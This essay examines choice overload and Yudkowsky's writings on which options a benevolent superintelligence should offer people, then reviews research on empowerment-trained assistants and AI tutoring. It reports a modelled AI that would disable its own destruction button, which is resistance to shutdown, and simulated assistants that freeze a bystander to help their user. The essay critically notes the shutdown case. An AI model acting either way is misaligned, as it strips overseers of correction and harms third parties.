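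This supports Yudkowsky's remark that people forced to choose between two terrible outcomes suffer whichever they choose. It also makes the remedy less clear, since people may resent having a decision taken from them even if making it would have hurt them.

### Does this justify limiting choice?

Barry Schwartz drew much larger conclusions from this kind of research, suggesting that the abundance of choice in rich countries might help explain rising depression and stagnant happiness. In *Do we have too much choice?*, Schmidt (2025) argues that the evidence doesn't come close to supporting this. He rejects what he calls the Sufficiency View, the view that expanding choice is an important goal only up to about the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. He defends Liberal Optimism, the view that it should remain an important goal far beyond that level.

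His argument depends on separating the harm of particular options from the harm of having more choice. Cigarettes harm smokers, and money lets people buy them, but it makes more sense to regulate cigarettes than to reduce everyone's income, because people can then still spend their money freely on other things. Schmidt adds that restricting a dangerous option can increase someone's freedom over a lifetime, because a smoker who dies ten years early loses the choices they would have had in those years.

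Choice overload would be a better argument for the Sufficiency View, since it concerns the number of options and not any particular option. Here Schmidt relies on the meta-analyses' mixed results and on what the experiments leave out. Most of them measure how people feel shortly after a single decision. Schwartz complained that buying jeans had turned into a daylong project, but someone who finds a better pair that way can keep buying the same style for years. Choosing a career from many possibilities may be stressful for months but beneficial for decades. Most of the studies are also about shopping, which is a poor guide to whether people would be better off with fewer possible careers or partners.

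Schmidt also cites an analysis of 56 countries by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, who found that people's happiness rose with their sense of free choice. This is weaker support than it sounds, because respondents rated how much choice and control they felt they had over their lives, not how many options they had. A person can feel more in control when choosing among 6 jams than among 24.

Because the experiments were short, they could also miss both the benefits of a well-chosen career and the harm of an option that stays in view for years, like a cigarette machine in the hallway or Yudkowsky's Devil. Schmidt has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown that choice in general should stop growing. That is compatible with most of *Harmful Options*, where the harm usually comes from a particular offer.

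His usual remedy for difficult choices is to add another option, letting someone else decide. A person who faces hundreds of healthcare plans and can ask an expert to pick out ten good ones has more freedom than before, and less work. This seems less likely to have helped the American parents, because they would still have had to decide whether to hand the decision to a doctor.

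## Which choices should a benevolent AI offer people?

*Harmful Options* ends by asking whether it would be kind for a mind far above ours to offer people choices it knows they will get wrong. A friend can only guess that you are about to make a mistake, but such a mind would know, because it would see people as flawed algorithms. Yudkowsky also doesn't want it to take away every choice, because that would reduce life to *Progress Quest*, a parody role-playing game that plays itself.

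The first commenter, whom Yudkowsky called Robin and who was almost certainly Robin Hanson, asked who you would trust to remove your choices, and whether someone you didn't trust might still be justified in removing them. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be simple if people always knew when to trust their own judgement, but that they don't, and neither does anyone discussing the question. He added that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them.

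Yudkowsky made an exception for parents. They know far more than their children, they have an inborn motive to care for them, and people have long experience of how the arrangement works out. He said he wasn't offering this as a metaphor for anything, but the comparison with AI is hard to avoid. A superintelligence would know far more than we do, but whether it cared about us would depend on how well its designers did their job, and nobody would have experience of living under one.

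### Powers people grow into

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in "Devil's Offers", the next post in the sequence, which discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In the novel, machine minds called Sophotechs will help people do almost anything peaceful, including destroy themselves. When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father warns him that he will have godlike powers but still have human passions. An adult can delete his own judgement in one rash moment, and nobody may restore it against his will. Yudkowsky thinks this is a terrible place for human beings to live, and that even people strong enough to choose correctly every time might not want to need that strength.

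Yudkowsky admits that when he was younger, he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He now believes he held this view partly because it was easy to sell to others, since a future full of dangerous options sounds less frightening if you can tell yourself that you would refuse them. He compares this to a man he knows who drives across the country because flying scares him, although flying is safer.

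His revised view depends on how people acquire a power. Forbidding them to use abilities they have grown into means protecting them from themselves, which he considers a drastic step. But an AI can simply decline to give people dangerous abilities before they are ready. Letting people sell such abilities to each other falls between these two cases. He suggests that the more dangerous an act is, the more of the work people should have to do unaided. Someone who wanted to stimulate her own pleasure centres would have to learn neuroscience first. For the worst dangers, she might have to discover the science herself, and an AI might even be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields. He hopes that by the time people are able to do themselves serious harm, they will be wise enough not to.

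An AI that could give people a textbook and doesn't has made a decision, and people who would have used the book well can fairly ask for a justification. Yudkowsky points out that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not giving people the option of floating off into space, but gravity, unlike the AI, can't do anything else.

### What the readers objected to

James Miller, a commenter, pointed out that Wright's characters can protect themselves by signing a "Werewolf Contract", which appoints a guardian who may use force to keep them away from addictions and harmful changes to their minds. Signing it once, in a sensible moment, is enough to guard against all later moments of weakness. The contract is a commitment like the house buyer's bet, except that it restrains the signer's own later self.

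Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract that lets the Church convert her back if she loses her faith. He argued that if the law refuses to enforce such contracts, it already relies on some idea of which states of mind are bad, and it might as well ban those states directly. Miller answered that there are too many possible situations to list in advance, whereas a guardian can judge each one as it comes. He also wanted protection only from temporary lapses, when his earlier self would be the better judge. This is convincing for an hour of drunkenness or despair, but much less so for a change of belief over ten years, where neither self is obviously saner.

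Yudkowsky had another answer, which was that Phaethon is too proud to sign the contract meant to make the other options safe. The Sophotechs' offers therefore harm him either way, because he must sacrifice his pride or risk a fate worse than death. This applies the argument of *Harmful Options* to the contract itself.

A reader called Cameron objected to the ban on textbooks because people would have to learn about dangerous powers by trial and error, without learning from anyone else's mistakes. He asked whether he could at least see the casualty statistics. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection was fair. He said he was used to AI research, where beginners fail to produce anything and so hurt no one. He thought a task should be hard enough that whoever completes it already understands the danger, such as building an AI without help on a 100 MHz computer. Difficulty doesn't seem to protect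 people in the same way when they perform brain surgery on themselves. Another reader noted that it is easier to learn how to make a change than how to fix one that has gone wrong.

As one commenter pointed out, being able to recreate a power from scratch is also not a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. Another replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need such signs, because it could predict each choice and block only the bad ones. But people would then no longer feel free, so Yudkowsky must have meant the rule as a compromise between danger and freedom. That is probably the best defence of the rule, though it means accepting that some people will suffer harm the AI could have foreseen.

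About three years later, a commenter proposed that the AI should by default refuse a few truly horrifying requests, such as a wish to be tortured forever, and otherwise do as people asked. Anyone who wanted more protection could tell it to hide temptations or refuse certain requests in future. This is closer in spirit to the Liberal Optimism that Schmidt defends in *Do we have too much choice?*, and it leaves most decisions about paternalism to the people affected. Someone would still have to decide what counts as horrifying, and another reader asked whether losing all friendship forever would qualify. The proposal also wouldn't protect people who, like Phaethon, turn down extra protection.

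A simpler suggestion was to make people wait. If a request took effect only after ten hours in which the person never changed their mind, one moment of weakness would not be enough to trigger it, and nobody would have to judge which choices were wrong. A trial period after the change, like the few seconds Windows gives you to confirm a new screen resolution, would be much less safe, because someone who has edited her own mind may no longer want to change it back.

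### Help that leaves the result up to you

In *Free to Optimize*, a later post in the sequence, Yudkowsky looks for a kind of help that avoids most of these problems. He begins with the rule that courts should follow precedent. He had assumed courts did this out of respect for the wisdom of the past, and was surprised to learn that the rule's purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can plan their lives around it.

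He worries that a very powerful helper could break the link between what people do and what happens to them. Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 this year. It has decided that you should have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million. If *w* is what you earn by your own efforts, you end the year with

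$$\max(w,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$$

and nothing you do makes any difference until you pass the million. Now suppose the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you are going to earn. You end up with *w* + 1,000,000, and every dollar you earn is a dollar more. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helps far more and interferes less.

Yudkowsky concedes that this is an odd thing to care about, since the same $250 could be welcome or unwelcome depending on how the AI decided to give it. A commenter put it more neatly by asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. That makes the preference look quite ordinary, because workers have the same complaint about a benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar they earn.

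Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a world with better rules than ours, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and with no "meddling gods" intervening beyond those rules. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. Fixed rules would also help with the Devil in *Harmful Options*, who does harm just by being able to grant wishes, because people who know that an AI never bends its rules don't have to keep turning down its favours.

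One reader doubted that the rules could be simple, because rules that protect people from the harms they care about might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. Everyone would then be living under an alien mind after all. A reply noted that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because their own minds work similarly. That gives less reason to expect that people could predict a mind much smarter than ours.

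Stable rules also don't settle what people should do with their time when an AI could do everything better. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a future in which nobody needs to study because an AI can put knowledge directly into their heads. Pleasure would be easy to supply there, but people's wish to be useful would be much harder to satisfy. The AI could leave some mathematics for people to discover, but a discovery means less if the AI had to avoid spoiling it. Yudkowsky's textbook ban has the same problem, since he hoped it would also give everyone the joy of a major discovery. Some people may not mind, just as many religious believers find their work meaningful although they think God could do it better.

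### Assistants trained to widen people's options

Today's AI assistants are far from seeing people as predictable algorithms, but their developers already have to decide what help to offer. Developers often train assistants on what users approve of at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about this. The study searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could disempower users in ways they would later regret. It found that these were a small share of conversations, but that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers allow that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI and not just a short-sighted one.

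Another approach is to train an assistant to increase "empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers had a language model estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in existing programs. They then trained the assistant to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make.

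Eighteen people tried the new assistant alongside an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they preferred the new one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and they were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint that every offer interrupts, though people may simply have liked being interrupted less. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the new assistant also beat several others limited to short suggestions or trained on them, so brevity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All the tasks were competition puzzles, where getting stuck on the wrong decision does little harm.

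The usual measure of empowerment takes no account of human error, so an AI that maximized it would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does. Suppose a menu has *k* items and the diner is 15 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other item. She then gets what she wants with probability 15/(14 + *k*). With the setting they favour, her power rises and falls with

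$$k\left(\frac{15}{14+k}\right)^2$$

The formula gives 1.76 for two items, peaks at 4.02 for fourteen, and falls to 1.73 for a hundred, so the diner would be slightly better off with two items than with a hundred. It captures the idea that a menu can be too long, but its ideal menu is strange, because with fourteen items the diner gets the wrong dish 46 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent with two. The formula also leaves out temptation and regret, which cause most of the harm in Yudkowsky's examples.

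Heitzig and Potham also show that their AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If someone makes a slip one time in ten, and the slips are independent, a single request for confirmation cuts wrong outcomes to about one in eighty. Asking for confirmation would do little to help Phaethon, because whatever tempted him to give the order would probably tempt him to confirm it.

The paper gives a fairly direct answer to Yudkowsky's closing question but doesn't prove it. Its AI would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they most probably wouldn't use them that way. It would also commit to its behavior in advance so that people could plan around it, much like the stable rules in *Free to Optimize*. In most versions of the model, the AI would usually let people pause it, but it would disable a button for destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help.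 An AI designed to protect people's options would therefore remove the one they would need most if its design turned out to be wrong. This raises Hanson's question about trust again, which a better formula for counting options doesn't answer.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that an AI do more to preserve people's future options the less sure it is of what they want. But the paper also warns that an AI's behaviour changes what people believe and prefer, so counting the outcomes they could still reach isn't enough.

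Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes in the way. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then checked whether the bystander had less control over events than with an assistant that moved at random. This happened in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, depending on what the assistant could do, and in 49 to 96 per cent when it instead tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The 96 per cent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns, which they often did when the bystander moved near the user.

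In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but had no reason to. Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for both people's empowerment. This helped the bystander in about half the layouts where there had been a problem, but the user reached fewer goals. The simulated people were very simple, but the result supports Dworkin's point that other people's options can make someone worse off.

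### Learning with a shortcut available

*Free to Optimize* also raises the worry that people will stop using their own strength once they can rely on help. Studies of AI in education bear on this more directly. In the best known, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school students and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without access, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI.

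The type of help made a large difference. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor with safeguards based on teachers' advice, which removed much of the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show students learned more than they would have without AI. The same paper describes a physics experiment in which students did learn more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in class.

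Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The experiment randomized access to AI but not how students used it, so those who used it as a tutor may have differed from those who had it write for them in other ways, such as how much they wanted to learn.

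Other experiments suggest that AI help affects more than what people learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found that people gave up sooner on mathematics and reading tasks after brief AI help. It also reports Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers with AI access came to understand an unfamiliar code library less well.

Some students would rather not have the option of being told the answer to a problem. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which simulated users ask an assistant to guide them through a problem without giving the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without revealing it. This is among the mildest forms of paternalism, because the student asked for the restriction.

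These experiments measure what happens when people have AI help and mostly use it, so none of them tests Yudkowsky's always-visible corridor, where the player never takes the easy route but enjoys the game less anyway. In a closer test, researchers would recruit people who had all decided to work unaided, put an AI button on the screen for half of them, and ask everyone afterwards how much they enjoyed the work.
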